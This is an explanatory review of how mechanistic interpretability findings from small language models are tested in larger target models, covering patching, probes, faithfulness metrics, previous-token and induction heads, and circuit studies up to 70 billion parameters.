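# Testing interpretability findings from small models in the large models they are meant to explain

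## What does it mean to test a small-model finding in the target model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. In much of its work on language models, researchers study a model that is small, or whose files anyone can download, and hope that what they find also holds in a larger model that matters more. The model they study is the proxy model, and the model they want to draw a conclusion about is the target model. To find out whether the finding holds in the target, they have to turn it into a prediction about the target and then check that prediction there.

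The hope that findings from small models will apply to large ones rests on the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn the same internal solutions to the same tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) argues that if this is true, work on a single small model may carry over directly to the models of real interest. Otherwise, it argues, the field may be wasting much of its effort and would do better to study those models directly or build tools that automate the job.

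### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all of today's models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The numbers a model computes along the way are called its activations. The word "eggs" has its own activations at each layer, and they differ depending on whether "a dozen" or "Easter" came before it.

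The residual stream is a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Two kinds of layer do the processing. MLP layers work on one token position at a time, while attention layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. In "Anna lent Tom her bike because he was late", a head might copy information about Tom to the position of "he". A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together carry out a task.

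A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, to detect whether they contain some information. For example, a probe might learn to tell complaints from praise using the activations a model produces while processing hotel reviews. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it.

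Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation to produce its output. The researcher runs the model on two texts, replaces an activation in one run with its value from the other, and checks whether the output changes. In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, the researcher takes an activation from "the capital of Italy is" and inserts it while the model reads "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information about which country is in question. The experiment can't detect information that the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

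Steering is also an intervention, but it adds a direction to the model's activations instead of substituting a value from another run. A researcher might average the activations for courteous emails, subtract the average for curt ones, and add the difference while the model drafts a reply to an angry customer. If the direction controls courtesy, the reply will be more polite.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem: single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is an SAE feature, which tends to fire on one recognisable concept. One feature might fire on text about bread, whether a recipe or a complaint about a stale loaf.

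### Why researchers start small

The most obvious reason to study small models is that they need much less computing power. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied four sizes of Pythia, an open family of models built for research, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Trott took nine versions of each size, trained from different random starting points, at 16 stages of training, and ran all 576 snapshots on a 2022 Mac laptop. By contrast, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to run.

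Larger models also run more slowly, which adds up because each patching experiment needs its own run and a search may try thousands of components. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed one patching run on 32 sentences at 0.07 seconds in a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 0.34 seconds in one of 8 billion. At those rates, ten thousand runs take about 12 minutes in the smaller model and nearly an hour in the larger. In much larger models, the work can become impractical. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of arithmetic sign errors, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran a full set of interventions on five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, but had the resources only to read the activations of a sixth, with 675 billion.

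Lack of access limits this testing more than lack of money does. Patching and SAEs require access to the model's internals, but the companies behind the most widely used models sell access only to outputs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that these services provide at most the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, and that those for the Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide even that.

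Small models also make it easier to repeat a training run. A finding from one run may be an accident of that run, and researchers need several runs of the same design to tell. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues want a standard research model to come in several versions trained from different random starts. They also want it to be open, cheap, and representative of other systems, with public training data. They warn, however, that a field that limits itself to toy models may develop methods that fail in the settings relevant to safety.

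Elhage and colleagues used an extreme version of the small-first approach. They studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96, and left the application to larger models for a later paper.

### The gap between the models studied and the models in use

The more a small model differs from its target, the more it matters to test the finding in the target. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who run a shared service for experiments inside large open models called the National Deep Inference Fabric, measured this gap in a survey of 184 interpretability studies, reported in the January 2025 revision of their paper. For each study, they recorded the largest model examined and its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Of the studies published since February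 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open models were available by then. The size gap also grew, with the median newly released model going from 2.7 times the size of the median model under study in 2019–2020 to 10.3 times by 2024.

*NDIF*, a conference poster from the same university, summarises the survey with one figure, a 40% performance gap on MMLU between commonly analysed models and frontier systems. The poster does not specify whether the gap is in percentage points or relative. The figure is easy to confuse with the 40% score in the paper, which is a threshold.

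The survey covers research up to 2024. The strongest closed models on its chart, such as OpenAI's o1, are now two years old, and some recent work, including the study of sign errors, uses open models of around 70 billion parameters. The survey's sample was drawn from the citations of one review article. It excludes studies that used only closed models, so it misses much of the research AI companies do on their own systems. It also excludes studies that used only custom-built models, which include many of the smallest toy models.

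Within those limits, the gap means that a typical published mechanism comes from a model far weaker than the ones people worry about, so applying it to those models is an extrapolation. In some cases there may be nothing to extrapolate from, because a model that scores near chance on an exam may not show the behaviour of interest at all. The findings could still be true in larger models, since MMLU measures only answers and two models with very different scores could share a circuit. Models of similar ability can also differ internally, so closing the gap would not show that a finding transfers.

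### From a pattern to a decision

The work of testing a proxy finding in a target falls into six steps.

1. Find a pattern in the proxy, for instance a direction in its activations that separates sincere reviews from sarcastic ones.
2. State the pattern as a prediction about the target, with the model, the kind of text and the expected result all named.
3. Choose a test that could prove the prediction wrong. A probe is enough for the claim that information is present. The claim that the model uses the information calls for patching or steering.
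4. Write down what would count as failure before seeing any results from the target.
5. Run the test on fresh examples, alongside controls that show what the same procedure yields when the prediction has no bearing on it.
6. Decide whether to rely on the finding, revise it or drop it.

Researchers often stop after the first step. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and they list convincing explanations that later turned out to be false. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers that make causal claims about model internals. None had a section on the assumptions those claims need, and they usually treated a good score on some validation measure as proof of the causal claim. The sample was small and hand-picked, but a second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, found a similar pattern. The exact counts in that audit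 depended on the coding rules.

Fixing the failure condition in advance matters because evidence from a model's internals is easy to reinterpret. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical pass marks, because a claim that misses its mark has failed in a specific way and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim that fits. The paper reports that three of the project's most useful results came from failures that the pass marks had made unmistakable.

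The study of sign errors shows the later steps in practice. In this common error, a model doing algebra or calculus writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, and then works correctly from that mistake to a wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 worked solutions to locate the layers responsible and to find a "minus" direction in the residual stream. They then froze their predictions and pass marks in a public code repository before testing them on 2,253 new solutions. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 held. They attributed some of the misses to quirks in the scoring rules they had fixed earlier. That may be right, but readers can tell from the frozen record that this explanation came after the results.

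Any steering test could use two controls from this study. The first applies a push of the same size in a random direction, to show how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. The random push flipped the sign in 1 case out of 923. The second control steers solutions that are already correct. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the minus direction repaired many wrong minus signs in determinant problems, but it also broke 131 of 138 correct ones. This showed that the direction represented "minus" rather than "mistake", which a test on errors alone would have missed.

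Sometimes a study is right to stop before running its causal test. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) reports a pilot in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check that the tasks and measurements were workable, followed by a design stage in a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model did not pass a strict behavioural screen, so the planned causal test did not go ahead at that stage, which left the prediction untested rather than refuted.

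### Three meanings of "it transferred"

When researchers report that a finding transferred, they may mean that the method still runs, that the behaviour is the same, or that the mechanism is the same. These claims differ greatly in strength.

A method still runs in the target model if it gives a usable result there, such as a trained probe or a map of important layers from patching. This is worth checking because some tools fail at scale for engineering reasons. But it is weak evidence about the model, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output.

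Sameness of behaviour means that the two models produce the same outputs, for example by making the same errors. Chlenski and colleagues tested how much this reveals about the reasons behind an answer. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time to see how far each deletion moved the answer. For the typical pair of models, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences matched at only 45%, and the effects of deleting single words at 17%. The 72% is partly due to capable models tending to reach the correct answer, and among questions with the same correct answer, most of the gap between the confidence and deletion figures disappeared. A deletion test shows only which parts of the text affect a model's answer, so two models could match on it and still compute their answers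 differently.

The strongest claim is that the two models use the same mechanism, which requires a definition of "same". Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models can correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they form during training, how they connect to other components, and what geometric shape they take in the model's numbers. Trott considers only the first strictly necessary. Even nearly identical models can match in some respects and differ in others. In the Pythia runs, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token formed after roughly two billion training tokens in every run, but their layer varied.

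In the study of sign errors, the three meanings lead to clearly different results. The same procedure ran on all five models, all five made the same kind of error, and the layers that determined the sign were mostly in the last quarter of each network. But in Qwen-2.5-72B certain layers pushed towards minus whatever the right answer was, while in Llama-3.3-70B a late layer reinforced whichever sign the model already favoured. In Phi-4, the smallest of the five, about 15 layers together determined the sign, and steering flipped only about 4% of its targets among the held-out minus-sign errors, compared with 13 of 14 for Llama on the calculus task.

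Agarwal and colleagues did not treat any of these models as a proxy for another. But suppose someone had studied only Phi-4 and predicted that Llama settles the sign late and that steering will hardly change it. The first prediction would have been right and the second badly wrong.

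## What does a finding in a small model predict about a larger one?

Researchers often report a finding as a location, such as "head 5 in layer 3 attends to the previous token". In that form it predicts nothing about any other model. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and the layer adds their outputs together, so swapping heads 5 and 9 along with their weights wouldn't change what the model computes. Which head learns which job depends on the random weights that training started from. Trott points out that even if two models share a design and training data, there is no reason to expect the same job at the same head number. The layer number is a little more informative, because layers run in a fixed order, but layer 3 is halfway through a model with six layers and close to the input of a model with 80.

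Some attention heads have no close counterpart in a second model, even if you ignore how the heads are numbered. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times, from a new random start each time. For each head in one run, they searched the same layer of every other run for the head with the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the best matches had an average similarity of 1.0 (identical) in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more consistent across runs than the heads were, so a finding about a direction in the residual stream may be more likely to carry over than one about a particular head. Bali and colleagues compared only models of the same design, none above 124 million parameters, which is an easier case than going from a small model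 to a large one.

### Five kinds of prediction

To predict anything about a second model, a researcher has to describe the head without using its number. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with cells in different animals, and they compare the cells by features such as gene expression, timing and connections. Trott's five respects in which circuits can correspond, called "axes of correspondence", adapt this idea. Suppose a head in a small model, on reaching a closing bracket, attends to the opening bracket that it pairs with. The five axes turn this into five predictions about the target:

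- Functional: the target has heads that attend from a closing bracket to its partner.
- Positional: those heads sit at a similar depth, either in the same layer or the same fraction of the way through the network.
- Developmental: they appear after a similar amount of training, say 5 billion tokens.
- Relational: they work with the same kinds of component, for instance heads that track how deeply the brackets are nested.
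- Configurational: their weights have the same geometric structure as in the small model.

If the functional prediction holds and one of the others fails, the target has the mechanism in a different form.

Trott argues that predicting a large model's circuits from a smaller one is useful even if automated tools can search the large model directly, because researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how the circuits they found resemble one another. A search through thousands of components will also nearly always turn up something, which is one more reason to fix the prediction in advance.

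### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads do something simple that helps with predicting the next token, so even very small models should have them. The test used the 576 Pythia checkpoints (saved stages of training) mentioned earlier, which come from nine random seeds at each of four sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each checkpoint processed sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words. Trott then gave every head a score for each sentence:

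$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the head's attention from token *i* that goes to the previous token. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.14 on a 20-token sentence, so a low score is not evidence of a previous-token head.

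Trott followed the highest score in each model through training. The score began to rise at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all sizes and seeds, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance and put the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000. The choice of story made almost no difference.

The fit is impressive, but any set of curves that stay flat and then rise at roughly the same time will fit a shared curve well. The timing is also less precise than it looks, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. Every Pythia model processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so they all reach about 2.1 billion tokens at step 1,000. A target model that processes more tokens per step would reach that token count before step 1,000, and this experiment can't show whether to base the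 prediction on steps or tokens.

Size had a smaller effect on the curves. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and peaked higher. If the trend continues, a 70B model (one with 70 billion parameters) should develop these heads no later than Pythia did. But the models in the experiment span a 30-fold range of sizes, and this prediction extrapolates to a model 170 times the size of the largest.

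The smallest model was also the least typical. For each model size, Trott divided the distance from the other sizes by the variation among that size's own seeds. The ratio was 11.4 for the 14M model and between 2.4 and 4.0 for the other three. The nine 14M runs were very similar to one another but different from the larger models, so consistency across seeds does not show that a model is a good proxy.

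Position was much less consistent than timing. In the 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across all sizes, attention to the previous token tended to be lower in later layers, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott switched to a score that compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, the timing results held but the positional results did not. Bali and colleagues give some support to a looser prediction based on relative depth. When they mapped heads from models of different depths by their attention patterns, heads at similar relative depths grouped together.

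Trott's experiment is limited mainly because it measured attention patterns rather than causal roles. A head can attend to the previous token without passing on anything that affects the output. Trott treats the pattern as necessary but not sufficient for calling a head a previous-token head.

### Algorithms that outlast their heads

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), did test causal roles. It followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four simple tasks. In one, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". The others required choosing a pronoun, a plausible later year, and a verb that agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much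 corrupting each connection between components would change the output. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

The heads in these circuits changed roles during training, so a head identified at one point may not do the same job later in the same run. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that role, and a head in layer 11 took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

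The algorithm for the name task persisted even when individual heads changed roles. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, a second group uses this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. For each step, Tigges and colleagues disabled the expected heads and compared the damage with the damage from disabling every head that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. These shares didn't shift sharply when heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

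The match across sizes was incomplete. The circuits in the larger models had duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the same word, but the circuit in the 160M model had none. Anyone using the 160M model to predict every type of component would have missed this type. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

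Extrapolating that growth to a 70B model of a different design would be risky. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values (the vectors it uses to match and copy information), with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. Across three tasks, circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads, while those in the multi-head models were spread over tens to hundreds. Pythia uses multi-head attention and the 70B Llama models use grouped-query attention, so this comparison suggests a small circuit in Llama, where extrapolating from Pythia would suggest a large one.

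Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. They also studied only one model family, and left the 6.9B and 12B models out of the circuit analysis because of the compute required. More recently, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports partial success in predicting larger models' circuits from smaller ones, across two model families and six tasks. For now, the safest prediction from a small model's circuit is that a larger model will follow the same sequence of steps, though the heads that carry them out, and the number of heads, may differ.

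### A worked example: previous-token heads in a 70B model

Suppose a researcher finds previous-token heads in Pythia-410M and evidence that they supply information to induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The target is Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total. The table orders six predictions from weakest to strongest, by how useful each would be to someone who wants to rely on the mechanism in the target. The functional axis appears twice, once for the attention pattern and once for its effect on the output. The table's numbers are illustrative, and the researcher would set them before running any tests.

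| Prediction for the 70B model | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Pattern: at least one head has an average previous-token score above 0.5 on new text. | No head scores above 0.5. |
| Depth: most of the 50 highest-scoring heads are in the first half of the layers. | Half or more of them are in the second half. |
| Timing: the highest score has begun to rise by the time the model has processed 4 billion tokens. | At 4 billion tokens, the highest score is still at its untrained level. |
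| Weights: the five highest-scoring heads typically rank in the top quarter of all heads for rotational structure. | Their median rank is below the top quarter. |
| Effect: disabling the highest-scoring heads lowers accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. | The two drops are about the same. |
| Wiring: blocking only the route from these heads to the induction heads stops the model continuing repeated sequences. | The model continues them as well as before. |

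The pattern prediction is almost certain to succeed, since only one head out of 5,120 has to pass. It is still useful as a quick first check, because if it failed there would be little point in testing the rest. The depth prediction is deliberately loose because position varied so much in Pythia. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) describe previous-token heads as concentrated in early layers and study two 70B Llama models, which gives the depth prediction some support at the right scale.

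Testing the timing prediction requires checkpoints from very early in training, which developers of large models seldom release. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the open model OLMo-3-7B has checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens, but Apertus-8B has them only about every 210 billion. Checkpoints also exist for two models close to the target's size. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65B model with training checkpoints, each matched to a chunk of the training data, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with the major intermediate checkpoints of a 70B model. If a model's earliest checkpoint comes well after 4 billion tokens, finding no such heads in that checkpoint could still refute the prediction, but finding them would not show that they formed near 2 billion tokens.

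The prediction about weights depends on how the target model represents word order. Llama and Pythia use rotary positions, which rotate the vectors a head compares by an angle that depends on each token's place in the text. Some older models, including GPT-2, instead add a learned position vector to each token. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) measured how strongly each head's comparison matrix rotates vectors as opposed to stretching them. In three rotary models, the five strongest previous-token heads had a median rank on this measure between the 79th and 89th percentiles of all heads in the model. In four models without rotary positions, the median was between the 14th and 26th. A researcher who generalized from GPT-2 to Llama would therefore have predicted the opposite of the actual result. Seven models is a small sample, and the largest had 8 billion parameters.

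*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) suggests a sharper version of this prediction. In Gemma 7B, previous-token heads rely on the highest rotary frequencies, the parts of the vectors that turn fastest from one token to the next. A model could still use the mechanism even if a prediction about its weights failed. When Li trained small two-layer models with penalties against particular weight structures, the models still learned to continue repeated sequences, but later. In Pythia, the rotational structure appeared at the same time as the behaviour, so researchers couldn't use it to forecast which heads would take on the role.

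Yang and colleagues come close to testing the effect prediction. They gave the models eight worked examples of a classification task followed by a new case, and averaged the results over six datasets. They chose which heads to disable using a score much like Trott's, but with total instead of average attention to the previous token. In Llama-2-70B, disabling the top-scoring 10% of heads cut accuracy from 80.57% to 33.11%, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 79.13%. Guessing among the permitted labels would score about 39% on average, so the model lost essentially all its ability to do the tasks. Yang and colleagues report that the results for their other models, including Llama-3-70B, support the same conclusion.

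This is strong evidence that heads chosen for this attention pattern matter in 70B models, although Yang and colleagues ran the two Llama models of that size in a compressed 4-bit form. It is weaker evidence of how many previous-token heads there are, because the 10% cut-off selects 512 heads in Llama-2-70B no matter how poorly the lowest-ranked ones fit the description. The random heads matched the chosen ones in number but not in layer. Disabling hundreds of heads of any kind in early layers might do more damage than disabling heads spread through the network, which is why the table specifies a comparison within the same layers.

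The evidence for the wiring prediction comes from much smaller models. For six induction heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, Li compared the weights each head uses to read its input with the weights earlier heads use to write their output. In every case, the best match among 60 to 176 earlier heads was the model's known previous-token head. This shows that the weights fit together, but not that the 70B model depends on the connection. Yang and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether it does, because disabling a head cuts all of its connections at once. When they gave the models no worked examples, so that the induction heads had nothing to copy, disabling the previous-token heads still disrupted the models' internal separation of the answer categories. At least some of what the previous-token heads contribute must therefore reach the output without passing through the induction heads.

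## What has patching shown when a circuit is looked for in a larger model?

Attention patterns and weights can only suggest what a component does, so circuit researchers usually test those suggestions with activation patching. They have applied the technique to models of up to 70 billion parameters, and so far it has scaled better than the explanations based on its results.

### Patching, step by step

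Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example in which the aim is to find where a model handles the identity of a landmark. The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome".
2. Choose a corrupted prompt that matches it in everything but the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris".
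3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation, for instance the output of one attention head, with the saved value.
5. Measure how far the answer has moved from Paris towards Rome, then repeat with the next component.

The measurement is usually a difference between logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Here it would be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose this comes to 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt, and 2 on the corrupted prompt with the patch. The patch has then recovered 75% of the difference:

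$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

Patching can't detect what the two prompts share, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching with the Louvre prompt can find components that respond to the landmark. To find components that track language, a researcher could keep the landmark and write the second prompt in Italian.

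The recovered fraction can also mislead, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer and a patch that only damages the model may push the logit difference up towards zero. In the example above, a patch that left the model with no preference between the two cities would score 25%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. They prefer logits to probabilities because an increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This matters when comparing a small model with a large one, since the large one often starts out more confident.

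### Restoring, ablating and backup components

The experiment above restores a clean value in a corrupted run. If the right answer returns, the patched activation was sufficient to restore it. In ablation, the researcher instead starts with a clean run and replaces a component's output with its value from the corrupted prompt, its average over many texts, or zeros. If the model no longer gives the right answer, it needed that component.

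A component can pass the restoration test and fail the ablation test, or the reverse. Suppose two heads each supply half of the information that a later layer needs. Restoring either head alone doesn't recover the correct answer, but ablating either one makes the model lose it. If each head supplies all the information, restoring either one recovers the answer and ablating either one has no effect. Restoration also tends to identify the late components of a circuit and miss the early ones, because the saved value of a late component already contains the results of everything before it.

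Some models have backup heads, which do little in normal operation but take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference. If a researcher ablates it and backups supply 1.4, the measured drop is only 0.6, which makes the head look far less important than it is. A small ablation effect in the target is weak evidence that the mechanism is missing, because the target might have the same mechanism as the proxy and more backups.

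### Scoring a whole circuit

Once a researcher has a proposed circuit, the natural check is to ablate everything outside it and see how well the model still does the task. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full model, *C* is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. With scores of 3 for the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. The arithmetic is the same as for the recovered fraction, but the experiment differs: one patch changes a single component and leaves the rest alone, while a faithfulness test changes everything except the circuit.

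Faithfulness scores can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tested circuits on sentences that invite a wrong reading partway through. In Pythia-70M, the circuits scored 0.20 for one kind of sentence and 3.48 for another. At 3.48, the circuit favoured one reading more than three times as strongly as the full model did, presumably because it left out components that push the other way. In a Gemma model, the corresponding scores were 0.07 and 0.23. The score of 0.07 implies that most of the mechanism lay outside the proposed circuit.

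The score also depends on how the researcher ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, which replacement values to use, and whether to intervene at every token or only some. Published studies have made these choices differently. A drop in faithfulness from 0.9 in a proxy to 0.6 in a target is hard to interpret unless researchers used the same procedure on both models.

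Mueller and colleagues did hold the procedure fixed, in four models from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 8B. They measured how far faithfulness differs from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. On the name task that Tigges and colleagues also used, the method that did best overall scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, with the best score in the largest. Random circuits scored around 0.7. On difficult school science questions, the same method scored 0.22 in Llama. Task difficulty therefore seems to matter more than model size, up to 8 billion parameters. But the name-task scores show only that a circuit for the task can be found in each model, and those circuits could be quite different.

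Two practical problems grow with model size. The first is computing time. Mueller and colleagues found exact patching too slow for the two larger models. Most searches in large models therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of every patch from a few runs, and some start from a learned map of a smaller model's circuit. The second problem is that the small model may fail the task. GPT-2 small answered only 6% of the benchmark's simplest multiple-choice questions correctly, so it has no working circuit to compare with Llama's.

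### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known attempt to extend a circuit finding from small models to large ones concerns induction heads. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt to improve its later predictions.

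The researchers studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and a difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.) Induction heads appeared in the same short period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a one-layer model could form induction heads, it showed the jump too.

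*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reports ablations for small models. In models with one to six layers and no MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the paper treats the ablations as only suggestive that induction heads were the main cause. It has no complete set of ablations for the full-scale series, which ran up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence there was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during training, and the timing was less precise because each model had about 15 saved stages of training, against 200 for the small ones. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and could also match words across languages, which made a broader role for induction heads plausible.

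Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for large models as correlational and warned against extrapolating across many orders of magnitude. They suggested that larger models might have room for other kinds of head that contribute to in-context learning. They also noted that their case was stronger for the point in training when induction heads form than for the end of training.

Later ablations supported several of these doubts. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. If a prompt lists ten words with their opposites, that output would represent something like "give the opposite". To find function-vector heads by patching, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task,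 replaced one head's activation with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads of each type in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten worked examples in each prompt. At first, both types seemed to matter. Disabling induction heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads, which agreed with earlier ablation studies, including one on a 66-billion-parameter model. But heads that score highly as one type tend to score fairly highly as the other. In most of the models, the strongest function-vector heads scored at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

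When Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment and spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, disabling induction heads did no more damage than disabling random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The two types mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between their effects widened with model size. A researcher who had studied only the 70-million-parameter model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in the larger ones. An ordinary ablation in a larger model would have seemed to confirm this mistake, because it would have removed some function-vector heads along with the induction heads.

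The two studies also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as size increased. The original finding therefore partly holds for general text prediction, but it doesn't explain how larger models learn a task from examples, which is what most people now mean by in-context learning.

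Training history helps to explain the change. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Tigges and colleagues saw similar role changes in other circuits. The early jump that Olsson and colleagues studied came before most function-vector heads existed.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on tasks with worked examples, but selected induction heads by their attention on random sequences, so it is less surprising that function-vector heads matter more on tasks with worked examples. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. They also tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters, and 11 of the 12 models come from the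 Pythia and GPT-2 families.

Induction heads remain important when the task is close to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers disabled every induction head while models predicted artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three models. The largest model may have had another way to do part of the task, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

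### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a circuit directly in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. They wanted to know how it answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the text of the correct answer to the letter beside it.

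No smaller Chinchilla model could have served as a proxy for the 70-billion-parameter one. When answering MMLU questions by letter, the 1-billion and 7-billion versions scored around chance (25% and 26%), while the 70-billion version scored 68%. The two smaller models also failed when the question only asked which option matched a given word.

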